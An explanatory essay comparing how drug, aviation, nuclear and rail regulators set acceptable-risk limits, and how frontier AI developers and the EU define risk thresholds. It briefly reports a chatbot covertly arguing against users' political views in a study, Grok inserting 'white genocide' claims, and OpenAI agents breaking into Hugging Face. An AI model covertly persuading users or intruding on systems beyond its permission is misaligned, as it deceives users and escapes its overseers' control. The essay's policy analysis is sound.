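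For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform. With some of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Review boards at Yale and Columbia deemed the study exempt. Eight weeks of this shifted support by about 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21. Paid recruits may behave differently from people who argue online by choice, which was one of the Zurich team's reasons for using a live forum.

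Companies can do something similar without an ethics committee. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The Common Rule does not require a company to seek approval before it changes what its chatbot tells millions of users, though other laws may apply, such as the EU's AI Act, which bans some manipulative techniques. The Zurich team, by contrast, faced an ethics review for an experiment on about a thousand posts because the experiment was meant to produce knowledge.

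The forum's moderators cared more about what happened to their users. They contrasted the Zurich study with OpenAI's tests of its models' persuasiveness, which used a downloaded copy of the forum and did not experiment on people without their consent. Commercial practice could also weaken the research standard over time. If meeting covert chatbots online becomes part of daily life, a board could more easily classify a study like Zurich's as minimal risk.

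### Releasing technology as a social experiment

The Belmont commission declined to make policy on "social experimentation" and left the problem to a successor body. Philosophers of technology later took it up. In their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a social experiment and argued that engineers should seek the informed consent of the people affected.

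In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to know its risks and benefits. Laboratory tests can reveal some of these, but society learns about others only by using the technology. He therefore proposes 16 conditions for a responsible experiment. For instance, there should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and those in charge should contain the hazards, increase the scale gradually, monitor the effects and be willing to stop. The people exposed should know about the experiment and be able to influence it and withdraw from it. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and any harm should be reversible or at least compensated.

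A developer could meet several of these conditions by offering a frontier model to a small group and watching for problems. If it instead publishes the model for anyone to download, it cannot stop the experiment, because it cannot recall the copies. Bystanders cannot withdraw from either kind of release.

Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, argued in 2006 that informed consent is the wrong standard for such public risks. Nobody can list in advance everyone whom a large project will affect. Requiring consent also gives each person a veto, and no country could build a railway if every resident along the route had one. Patients usually accept or refuse a treatment someone else has proposed, whereas citizens should be able to help choose among the alternatives. On this view, the authority to impose a public risk has to come from a democratic process, such as a vote in parliament or a decision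 by a regulator that parliament has authorized. People living under a flight path have not individually consented to the risk of a crash, but they can vote for the legislators who oversee aviation.

Democratic approval seems the better standard for harm to third parties from frontier AI, since individual consent would be impossible to obtain or would block every release. Van de Poel's framework also includes democratic approval, so the disagreement is mainly about how much additional protection individuals should have. They need some, because a majority can vote for a risk that falls mostly on a minority. National approval also leaves out people abroad. Criminals could use a model released in the US to attack a hospital in Kenya, where patients have no vote on American AI law.

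## How medicine, aviation and nuclear power chose their limits

Regulators must decide how large a risk is acceptable, as well as who may bear it and who may approve it. They have not found a way to calculate an acceptable amount of harm from first principles, so they start from risks they already know. The FDA compares a drug's harms with those of the disease. Aviation regulators started from past accidents, nuclear regulators from the dangers of everyday life, and French railway regulators from the safety of existing lines.

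### Comparing a drug with the disease

Natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves, sometimes leaving people unable to walk. The FDA approved it in November 2004. Three months later, after three trial participants developed a rare brain infection called progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy, the manufacturer withdrew the drug and the FDA put trials of it on hold. Two of the three died.

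Doctors then re-examined people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found no more cases of PML. In a 2006 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Tarek Yousry and colleagues put the risk at about one in 1,000 over an average of 18 months' treatment. With so few cases, the true risk could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.2 to 2.8 in 1,000.

A risk of that size would probably rule out a new headache pill. But MS is a serious disease, and natalizumab was about twice as effective as the available drugs at preventing relapses, according to California Healthline's *FDA Approves Restricted Return of Tysabri*. In a two-year trial, disability worsened in about 17% of patients on natalizumab and 29% of those on a placebo. For every 1,000 patients treated, that means disability would worsen in roughly 120 fewer, while about one would develop a brain infection. This comparison somewhat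 overstates the drug's benefit, since most patients could have taken another medicine instead of a placebo. It also requires weighing disability against possible death, and there is no formula for doing that.

The FDA let natalizumab return in June 2006, mainly for patients who had not responded to other treatments or could not tolerate them. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab*, the agency's advisers had recommended mandatory registration and regular follow-up. Only certified providers could prescribe the drug, and they had to counsel patients about the risk and check them at three months, at six months and every six months after that. The manufacturer also had to follow 5,000 patients for five years. These restrictions directed the drug to the people with the most to gain and gave doctors a better chance of catching an infection early.

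Two new cases of PML appeared in 2008, by which time about 39,000 people worldwide had taken the drug. A presentation at the National Academies reported 401 cases by September 2013 and gave separate risks for patients with antibodies to the JC virus, which causes PML.

| Time on natalizumab | Never took other immune-suppressing drugs | Had taken such drugs before |
|---|---|---|
| 1–24 months | Under 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
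| 25–48 months | 3 in 1,000 | 13 in 1,000 |
| 49–72 months | 7 in 1,000 | 9 in 1,000 |

The original estimate of one in 1,000 was therefore about right for some patients and more than ten times too low for others. Doctors can now test for the antibodies and reconsider the drug after two years, which they couldn't have known to do in 2006.

This way of choosing a limit takes into account what happens to patients if the regulator says no, but two competent reviewers could look at the same evidence and disagree. The FDA now organises such decisions under headings for the condition, the existing treatments, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them, but it doesn't give each a fixed weight. The right decision can also change over time. The National Academies presentation described natalizumab's return as "plainly needed" in 2006 because there were few alternatives, and noted that regulators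 had since approved others. It is also uncertain how much the restrictions reduced the risk. In *Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) in Natalizumab-Treated Patients*, a presentation on the experience of the FDA's neurology division, Katz asks "Does it really help?" after crediting the programme with producing up-to-date figures on new cases.

### A numerical limit for diabetes drugs

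The FDA has occasionally set a numerical limit on risk. In 2007, the cardiologist Steven Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a popular diabetes drug, and found that patients taking it had 43% higher odds of a heart attack. This was alarming because people with diabetes already have a high risk of heart disease. The FDA had approved the drug for lowering blood sugar, and the trials behind that approval were too small to determine its effect on the heart.

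In December 2008, the FDA told companies developing drugs for type 2 diabetes to rule out a large increase in heart risk. Companies had to divide the rate of serious events, such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths from heart disease, among patients on the drug by the rate in a comparison group. A ratio of 1.3 means the rate was 30% higher with the drug. Because a trial gives only an estimate, the FDA applied its limit to the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the highest ratio compatible with the data.

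Before approval, the upper end had to be below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could usually sell the drug but had to run another trial to show that the figure was below 1.3.

Suppose a company gives its drug to half the participants in a trial, and 60 people in each half have a heart attack or similar event. The ratio is 1, but the upper end of the confidence interval is about 1.4, so the company can sell the drug but must keep studying it. If a larger trial records 300 events in each half, the ratio is still 1, but the upper end falls to about 1.2, which meets the final limit. The upper end falls because the larger trial measures the drug's risk more precisely, even though the drug is no safer.

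The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 specified how much uncertainty the FDA would accept at each stage, and did not mean it was content with 80% or 30% more heart attacks. Trials of a drug with no effect on the heart need about 122 events for a 90% chance of meeting the 1.8 limit, and about 611 for the same chance of meeting 1.3. If 2% of patients have an event each year, that means following about 6,100 patients for a year in the first case and 30,500 in the second. Demanding 1.3 from the start would have made the trials before approval five times larger and kept useful drugs from patients for longer. The 1.8 limit seems to have been a compromise between certainty and delay, and there is no biological reason for that exact number.

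Companies then tested the new drugs in more than 100,000 patients. The trials did not find the increase in heart attacks and strokes that the FDA had feared, and some found a benefit. In a 2015 trial with 7,020 patients, those who took empagliflozin had 14% fewer major events than those on a placebo, and 38% fewer died of cardiovascular disease. The results also showed that the rule could miss some harms. Saxagliptin easily met the limit, with a ratio of 1.00, but patients taking it had 27% more hospital admissions for heart failure, which the main ratio did not count.

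In 2018 the FDA's advisers voted ten to nine to keep the requirement, but the FDA withdrew it in March 2020. It reasoned that the completed trials gave no reason to suspect every new diabetes drug of harming the heart. It proposed that companies instead collect broader safety data, including more on older patients and those with kidney or heart disease. The case against rosiglitazone had also weakened, and the FDA had lifted most of its restrictions on that drug in 2013.

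The rule was useful even though the agency later dropped it. It led companies to gather evidence they had little reason to gather on their own, including evidence of benefits that changed how doctors treat diabetes. But it was expensive, and the agency could justify it only while the suspicion behind it remained plausible.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The FAA traces its limit for catastrophic failure conditions, one in a billion per flight hour, to British regulators' work on the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s.

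1. Severe accidents were happening about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, as opposed to causes such as pilot error or weather. The regulators therefore wanted fewer than one severe accident per 10 million hours from system faults.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share. One in 10 million divided by 100 is one in a billion.

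In mathematical notation, 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

The Concorde standard had limited the combined probability of all catastrophic conditions, but regulators found it impractical to analyse every hazard together and show that the total was low enough. They therefore gave each condition a fixed share of the total, so that engineers could work on them one at a time. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and kept the same limit for each catastrophic condition in its current circular, AC 25.1309-1B, published in August 2024. The corresponding limits are about one in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" condition and one in 100,000 for a "major" one.

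The accident rate was a round number, the 10% was a rough estimate and the 100 conditions were an assumption. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA also allows a result up to three times the limit to count as "on the order of" one in a billion.

Even the intended total would allow several accidents across a large fleet. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours. A single condition exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of occurring in that time. A hundred such conditions would cause about nine accidents, although the FAA's stated aim is that none should be expected to occur during the life of the whole fleet. Most conditions are presumably well below the limit.

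The FAA has other requirements besides the one-in-a-billion limit. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. Separate rules cover latent failures, which stay hidden until something else goes wrong. In one example in the circular, two failures have a combined probability of one in a billion, but the design is still unacceptable because one of them is latent and has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, above the maximum of 1 in 1,000. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a calculation that puts it below one in a billion is not enough.

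The one-in-a-billion limit also depends on engineers classifying failures correctly, because it applies only to those they class as catastrophic. Boeing rated a malfunction of MCAS, an automatic control system on the 737 MAX, as only "major" in normal flight, partly because it expected pilots to react quickly. The limit therefore did not apply to the malfunction. MCAS contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

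The FAA says that its figures are not accident-rate goals, and that it has kept them because the safety achieved in service "continues to be acceptable". This is a better justification than the original arithmetic. It rests on decades of flying with the number and the other design rules together, so it isn't evidence that the number would work without them. (Showing that a failure really is that rare is a separate problem of evidence.)

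### The American nuclear safety goals

For its first decades, the American nuclear industry had no numerical definition of "safe enough". The law required "adequate protection" of the public but did not define the term. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission asked the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to explain its aims more clearly.

The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes several of the proposals that followed, including one from the agency's advisory committee, which compared nuclear power with coal. The committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, roughly what a large reactor generates in a year. For the same amount of nuclear electricity, it proposed an upper limit of ten delayed cancer deaths and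 a goal of fewer than two. It also gave slightly more weight to an accident that killed many people at once than to the same number of separate deaths.

The policy that the NRC adopted in 1986 compares the risk with the other dangers in people's lives. It has two numerical goals:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
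- For people living within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Industry guidance that the NRC has endorsed for new reactor designs translates these goals into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for cancer death. These figures imply that about 5 in 10,000 Americans die in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 die of cancer.

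The NRC chose 0.1% because it thought the ratio was low enough that people near a plant would have "no special concern". It did not derive the figure from anything more basic, and it added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Much the same argument could have supported 1% or 0.01%.

Calculating how many people a reactor accident would kill is difficult, so in practice the NRC relies mostly on stand-ins. The main one is that severe damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Another benchmark, for a large early release of radioactive material, is once in 100,000 years. The NRC uses these benchmarks mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole are strict enough. They are not conditions of a licence, because the NRC decided in 1990 that risk calculations were still too uncertain for that.

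The goals limit each person's risk but not total deaths, so a plant with 100,000 neighbours could meet the cancer goal with one expected death every five years, and one with a million neighbours could meet it with two a year. The NRC's 1983 draft also left out sabotage because there was no basis for measuring the risk.

The goals also do not cover contaminated land. The 2011 Fukushima accident forced more than 100,000 people from their homes but caused few if any immediate deaths from radiation, so most of its damage would fall outside both goals. NRC staff later gave the commissioners the option of exploring a policy on property damage, and most of the agency's advisory committee supported it. In 2013 the commissioners decided only to update their guidance on costs and benefits, and the safety goals have not changed since 1986.

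### Britain's three bands

British regulators divided risk into bands instead of choosing a single limit. In 1986, a public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, publish the levels of nuclear risk it considered tolerable. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) and revised it in 1992.

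The regulator refuses risks in the top band because they are too great. Risks in the bottom band are "broadly acceptable", meaning they are so small that nobody needs to spend more on reducing them. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). HSE distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable". People who tolerate a risk put up with it for the sake of some benefit, and expect someone to keep it under review and reduce it where possible.

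HSE set the boundaries of the bands by looking at risks people already faced. Few large groups of British workers faced an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000. Groups that came close included coalface miners and offshore oil workers. HSE took 1 in 1,000 as the most that any large group of workers should tolerate.

HSE thought the maximum for members of the public should be at least ten times lower, or 1 in 10,000 a year, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. After an inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, it adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear power stations. The broadly acceptable level was 1 in a million, about the same as the risk of electrocution at home.

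The ALARP rule is important because it still applies when a risk is well below the maximum. The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine operator should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. As HSE explains, the court held that an operator must weigh the risk against the measures needed to eliminate it. The operator can refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

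Suppose 100 factory workers each face a 1 in 10,000 risk of death a year, and a new guard on the machinery would halve that risk. Over 20 years the guard would prevent 0.1 expected deaths. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. The factory would have to install a guard that cost £150,000, and probably one that cost £300,000, because the law requires a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. It would not have to spend £5 million. As well as the risk, the answer depends on the value assigned to preventing a death and on what counts as grossly disproportionate.

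The Hinkley Point inquiry had suggested an average risk of no more than 1 in 5,000 for workers at a plant. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on whether one counts contractors and staff who don't work with radiation, so a plant could lower its average by including more office workers.

For accidents that could kill hundreds of people, HSE made comparisons with other large hazards. The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from flooding, had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. After safety improvements, the industrial sites on Canvey Island, east of London, had about a 1 in 5,000 annual chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. From these "rough comparisons" HSE suggested that society would tolerate at most a 1 in 1,000 annual chance of a major accident and would prefer less than 1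 in 5,000. It added that people might reasonably hold nuclear power to a stricter standard, since a country can choose whether to have it.

Two examples are a thin basis for a national standard, but the bands spread well beyond nuclear power. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) applied them to other industries, and most respondents to the consultation were in favour. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues confirm in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that companies use the document widely, but they think many companies use such targets badly.

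### At least as safe as the old system

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Nobody has to decide what a life is worth or how much risk is tolerable in the abstract, because passengers already use the existing system.

The word "overall" gives engineers some freedom. A driverless metro might have slightly more accidents at the doors and still pass if it had far fewer collisions. The rule also tightens over time, because a new metro that turns out safer than the old one can become the standard for the next.

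Comparing a new system with its predecessor has limits. The first system of its kind has no predecessor, and a dangerous predecessor makes the test too easy to pass. The comparison is also little help in judging the risk of accidents that the old system could not have had.

A German alternative, minimum endogenous mortality, can be applied to a system that has no predecessor. It starts from the age group with the lowest death rate, children and teenagers from about 5 to 15, whose annual risk of death is taken to be 2 in 10,000. A new technical system may add no more than a twentieth of that, or 1 in 100,000 a year. The reasoning resembles that of the American nuclear goals, but the baseline is the healthiest people rather than the average person. The fraction is small because people use many technical systems at once, but the choice of a twentieth is about as arbitrary as the NRC's 0.1%.

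### Whether existing risks show what people accept

Most of these methods assume that the risks people already live with are a guide to what they find acceptable. The American engineer Chauncey Starr made the classic case for this in a 1969 article in *Science*. He argued that society finds a reasonable balance between a technology's risks and benefits by trial and error, so historical accident data should reveal that balance.

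Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as hunting, skiing, smoking and flying. He compared these risks with the benefits, which he measured by what people spent on an activity or what it added to their income. He concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones that provide similar benefits. He also found that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people would tolerate about eight times the risk from a technology that is twice as beneficial.

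Starr's method relies on what people do, which is often more informative than what they say in a survey. But it treats any existing risk as one that people have accepted. Workers in a dangerous factory may not know the danger or may have no other job, and people living downwind may never have had a say. Past decisions also reflect the political power of those who made them. If a society has been too careless about a hazard for 50 years, a limit set by this method will be too lax as well.

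For a 1978 article called "How safe is safe enough?", Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. The participants, recruited through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, also said how much safer each one had to be to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They then rated the risks on nine qualities, including whether people take them voluntarily, whether people can control them, how new they are and how much dread they inspire.

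The participants thought that most of the current risks were too high, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's view that society has already found a reasonable balance. They agreed with him that more beneficial activities could carry more risk, and that voluntary risks deserve a more lenient standard. But they also wanted stricter limits for risks that they could not control, did not understand or particularly dreaded.

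A sample of 76 people from one civic group can't establish what a whole country would accept, and people asked about 30 hazards in one sitting may give answers they haven't thought much about. But the main finding has held up well in later research on risk perception, and HSE took a similar view, noting that people seem more willing to tolerate about 40 deaths a year from electricity in the home than a more insidious danger such as poisoning. It argued that because people disagree about such things, the decision to take major risks belongs to public discussion and representative institutions, with experts advising.

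Dread is arguably a poor reason to spend more on preventing one death than another. If a regulator spends £10 million to prevent one death from radiation when the same money could have prevented five on the roads, four more people die. But control and consent are reasonable concerns, because a person living beside a reactor can't avoid the risk the way a climber can by turning back when the weather changes. Regulators should probably set stricter limits where people have no choice or control, and be more sceptical of stricter limits where the only difference is that one death is more frightening to imagine.

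There is no settled figure for how much stricter limits should be for involuntary risks. Starr's data implied that people accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times as high as involuntary ones, while HSE set the maximum risk for the public at a tenth of that for workers. The two ratios are not strictly comparable, since many people have a limited choice of jobs and so don't take on workplace risks entirely voluntarily. But a regulator who applied Starr's factor to the workers' limit would have set a much lower limit for the public than HSE did.

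### What the sectors have in common

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a comparison by Behrens and Özcan for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, reviewed nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. It found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and weigh it against the technology's benefits. Developers then have to show that their products meet that level, and outside inspectors check them repeatedly.

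This division of labour holds whether or not the limit is a number. The FDA had no maximum rate of brain infections for natalizumab, but the manufacturer could not put the drug back on sale until the agency agreed. Behrens and Özcan overstate the role of numbers when they describe the American figure for core damage as one that operators must show they meet, because the NRC treats it as a benchmark, not a licensing standard. They also show that countries with similar technology can choose different figures, since the French figure for core damage is ten times stricter than the American one.

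They also observe that regulators often introduced risk limits only after an accident. For example, the US adopted safety rules for federal dams in 1978, two years after the Teton Dam in Idaho collapsed. The nuclear goals and the diabetes rule fit this pattern. Concorde is an exception because regulators wrote its standard before the aircraft carried passengers, though they could draw on decades of accidents involving other aircraft.

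Unlike most of these limits, the American rules for commercial rocket launches control both the risk to each person and the total harm. A launch may expose any one member of the public to no more than a 1 in a million chance of death or serious injury, and the expected number of such casualties among the public as a whole may not exceed 1 in 10,000. A launch over a city therefore has to meet a stricter standard per person than a launch over a few farms. Both limits apply to each launch separately.

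The limits also differ in who bears the risk and what the regulators used for comparison.

| Sector | Limit | Unit | Who bears the risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natalizumab | No fixed number; benefits must outweigh harms | Patients treated | Patients with MS | Severity of the disease and lack of alternatives |
| Diabetes drugs, 2008–2020 | Upper confidence bound of 1.8 before approval and 1.3 after | Ratio of heart events to those in a comparison group | Patients with type 2 diabetes | Compromise between certainty and delay |
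| Aircraft systems | 1 in a billion | Flight hour, for each catastrophic failure condition | Mainly passengers and crew | Accident rate in the 1960s, divided among causes |
| US nuclear power | 0.1% of other accident or cancer risk | Person per year, for each plant | People living nearby | Ordinary risks of life |
| UK workers | 1 in 1,000 | Death per person per year | Workers | Most dangerous common jobs |
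| UK public | 1 in 10,000; 1 in 100,000 for new nuclear plants | Death per person per year | People living nearby | A tenth or less of the workers' limit |
| UK, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | Death per person per year | Anyone exposed | Risks that people ignore in daily life |
| French rail | At least as safe overall as a comparable system | Varies with the comparison | Passengers, staff and others | Safety of existing lines |
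| German rail | 1 in 100,000 | Death per person per year | Anyone exposed | A twentieth of the risk to the safest age group |
| US rocket launches | 1 in a million per person; 1 in 10,000 expected casualties in total | Launch | The public | Separate limits on individual and total risk |

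## Choosing a limit for a frontier AI model

The FDA could weigh the risks of natalizumab against the harm caused by multiple sclerosis, and British regulators could compare the risks of a reactor with those of a coal mine. A frontier model does not treat a particular disease and has no long accident record. Most proposed limits are therefore based on what the model can do or how it compares with models already on the market, and very few include a number.

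### Working back from a tolerated risk

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because a risk threshold refers directly to the harm people want to prevent. It also lets a company compare different kinds of danger. Suppose a developer has one spare team of engineers, who could work on blocking requests about either pathogens or hacking. If its model has reached the "High" level in both areas, the levels don't show where the team would do more good. Estimates of the expected deaths and damage would. Writing down the limit early also makes it harder for a company to decide, a week before release, that whatever risk it has just found is acceptable.

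But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. Two competent teams might put the yearly chance of the same AI-assisted attack at 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and a company in a hurry could choose the lower estimate. For that reason, Koessler and colleagues would base most decisions on capability thresholds, which companies would derive from their risk thresholds. They would give risk estimates a more direct role if the estimates improved.

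A developer would start with the risk it tolerates and describe the steps by which a model could contribute to the harm. It would then ask experts how capable a model would have to be before the risk exceeded the limit, and set the capability threshold somewhat below that level to leave a margin for error. After that, it could test each new model for the capability without estimating the risk from scratch. The weak point is the experts' judgement, which also goes out of date as attackers get better tools and defenders fix old flaws.

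### Pairing capabilities with safeguards

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, developed this idea into a fuller method for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. A developer first sets a tolerance, preferably as a probability and a severity per year. It then chooses a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a hacking test, and a "key control indicator", which measures how well the safeguards work. Once the model crosses a threshold on the risk indicator, the safeguards must reach a matching threshold on the control indicator. The developer must stop development until they do.

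A fictional example of the method uses Cybench, a set of hacking tasks. If a model solves 60% of them, the developer must secure it against theft to a specified level, to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. Setting any two of the tolerated risk, the model's capability and the safeguards determines the third.

As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose 50 criminal groups a year try to use a model for an attack that would cause $500 million in damage, and the tolerance is again a 1% chance of such an attack each year.

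| Chance that one unblocked attempt succeeds | Yearly chance of at least one success without safeguards | Share of attempts that safeguards must stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | About 10% | 90% |
| 1% | About 40% | 98% |
| 5% | About 92% | 99.6% |

A safeguard that was good enough for the weakest model would let through 25 times the acceptable number of attempts on the strongest one. Real cases are harder, because a more useful model would probably attract more criminals, and those who fail can try again. Campos and colleagues therefore also want developers to track outside indicators, such as how often criminals use language models. They add that few safeguards exist against the most serious risks, so developers may have to limit capabilities instead.

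Under this method, the tolerance is a budget that a developer can divide among capabilities according to their benefits and its own priorities. A company that wants to sell a coding assistant might allot more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. This is efficient, but the people who bear the risk have no say in how the company divides it. Campos and colleagues accept that regulators should in principle set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until they do, developers should publish their own tolerances after consulting the public.

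Their comparison with aviation also shows how easily a number can change meaning between sectors. They present one in a billion flight hours as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, but the FAA applies that figure to each failure condition separately, and originally assumed there could be up to 100 of them. An AI regulator who applied it to all catastrophes combined would be about 100 times stricter than the FAA. The figure also assumes that engineers can list the failure conditions and that one hour of flight is much like another, and neither assumption holds for a general-purpose model.

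### Which harms count as intolerable

Most developers' thresholds cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control. The first draft of *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from November 2024, had a similar focus and covered only malicious use. After workshops with people from companies, universities, governments and civil society, the team at the University of California, Berkeley, added harms that build up gradually. The final list has eight categories: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, model autonomy, manipulation, deception, toxic content, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

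The longer list matters because some harms build up from many smaller ones. If thousands of employers use a model that unfairly rejects older applicants, the total damage could be large even though no single rejection is a catastrophe. Such harms can also be easier to measure than the risk of a biological attack. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a hiring procedure may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. A tool that shortlists 50% of younger applicants and 35% of older ones would fail a similar test for age, because the older group's rate is only 70% of the younger group's.

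For each category, Raman and colleagues advise developers to estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, compare the model with a suitable base case and leave a margin of safety. They want developers to settle the thresholds with outside groups, and prefer "good, not perfect" thresholds to waiting for better evidence. They don't draw the red lines themselves, so whoever uses their advice still faces the hardest part of the choice. They also warn that estimates for rare catastrophes may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line.

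Governments have looked for wider views too. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU said they intended to define thresholds, and Raman and colleagues note that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked for public input on them. Such consultation can show which harms people care about, but it is less likely to produce an acceptable probability for those harms, since most people have little experience comparing a 1 in 10,000 chance with a 1 in a million chance.

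### What the EU asks developers to justify

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring a limit. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's duties for models with "systemic risk". By default, this category includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold determines which models face extra duties, not how much harm is acceptable.

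Signatories must define and justify the criteria by which they decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. These criteria are normally measurable tiers based on capabilities, and signatories can add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, signatories can use other criteria. They must also allow a safety margin for weak evidence and for safeguards that may fail, and judge the overall risk as well as each risk separately. They may go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable.

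The code doesn't specify an acceptable probability of harm, so two companies could sign it and accept very different risks. A developer can also meet much of the requirement with its existing capability thresholds. The duty to justify them is probably the more useful part, because a regulator can ask why a company didn't choose a stricter tier. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, uses a single set of processes to cover the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic risks, although the two laws define the harms differently.

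### What the leading developers refuse to accept

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, describes catastrophic risk in words, citing harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It gives no percentage for "significantly". Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. This resembles the FDA's benefit-risk assessment, except that Anthropic judges its own models.

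In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

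OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines harm more concretely. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI must sufficiently minimise the risk of such harm before it releases a model with "High" capability. For a "Critical" model, safeguards must be in place during development. The framework doesn't set an acceptable probability of severe harm.

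These standards may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked new safeguards to early evidence about Astra and to an incident in which the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework.

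In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each "critical capability level" at the minimum abilities the model would need. Without safeguards, a model at that level may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm". The level is only one part of the decision about whether a risk is acceptable, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it now makes such decisions explicitly. The latest update, in April 2026, also added lower "tracked" levels. frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes these but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

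The definitions of harm differ enough to affect what a company looks for. An AI-assisted attack that killed 500 people would exceed the thresholds in California's SB-53 (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries) and xAI's 2025 policy (100 deaths). It might not count as severe harm under OpenAI's definition, and it would probably not come close to destabilising the world.

Some of the most exact figures in these policies concern the speed of AI research. Anthropic treats a doubling in the rate of AI progress as a threshold if automated research is a plausible cause. OpenAI's threshold is a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Companies can measure speed more easily than danger, but neither figure measures how much harm faster progress would cause.

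### How the December 2025 assessment scored them

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI researchers, scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria. On setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine each scored less than 10%. Meta did best because it named specific outcomes it wanted to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. No company stated a limit that combined severity with probability, and almost none described how they would consult outsiders about setting one.

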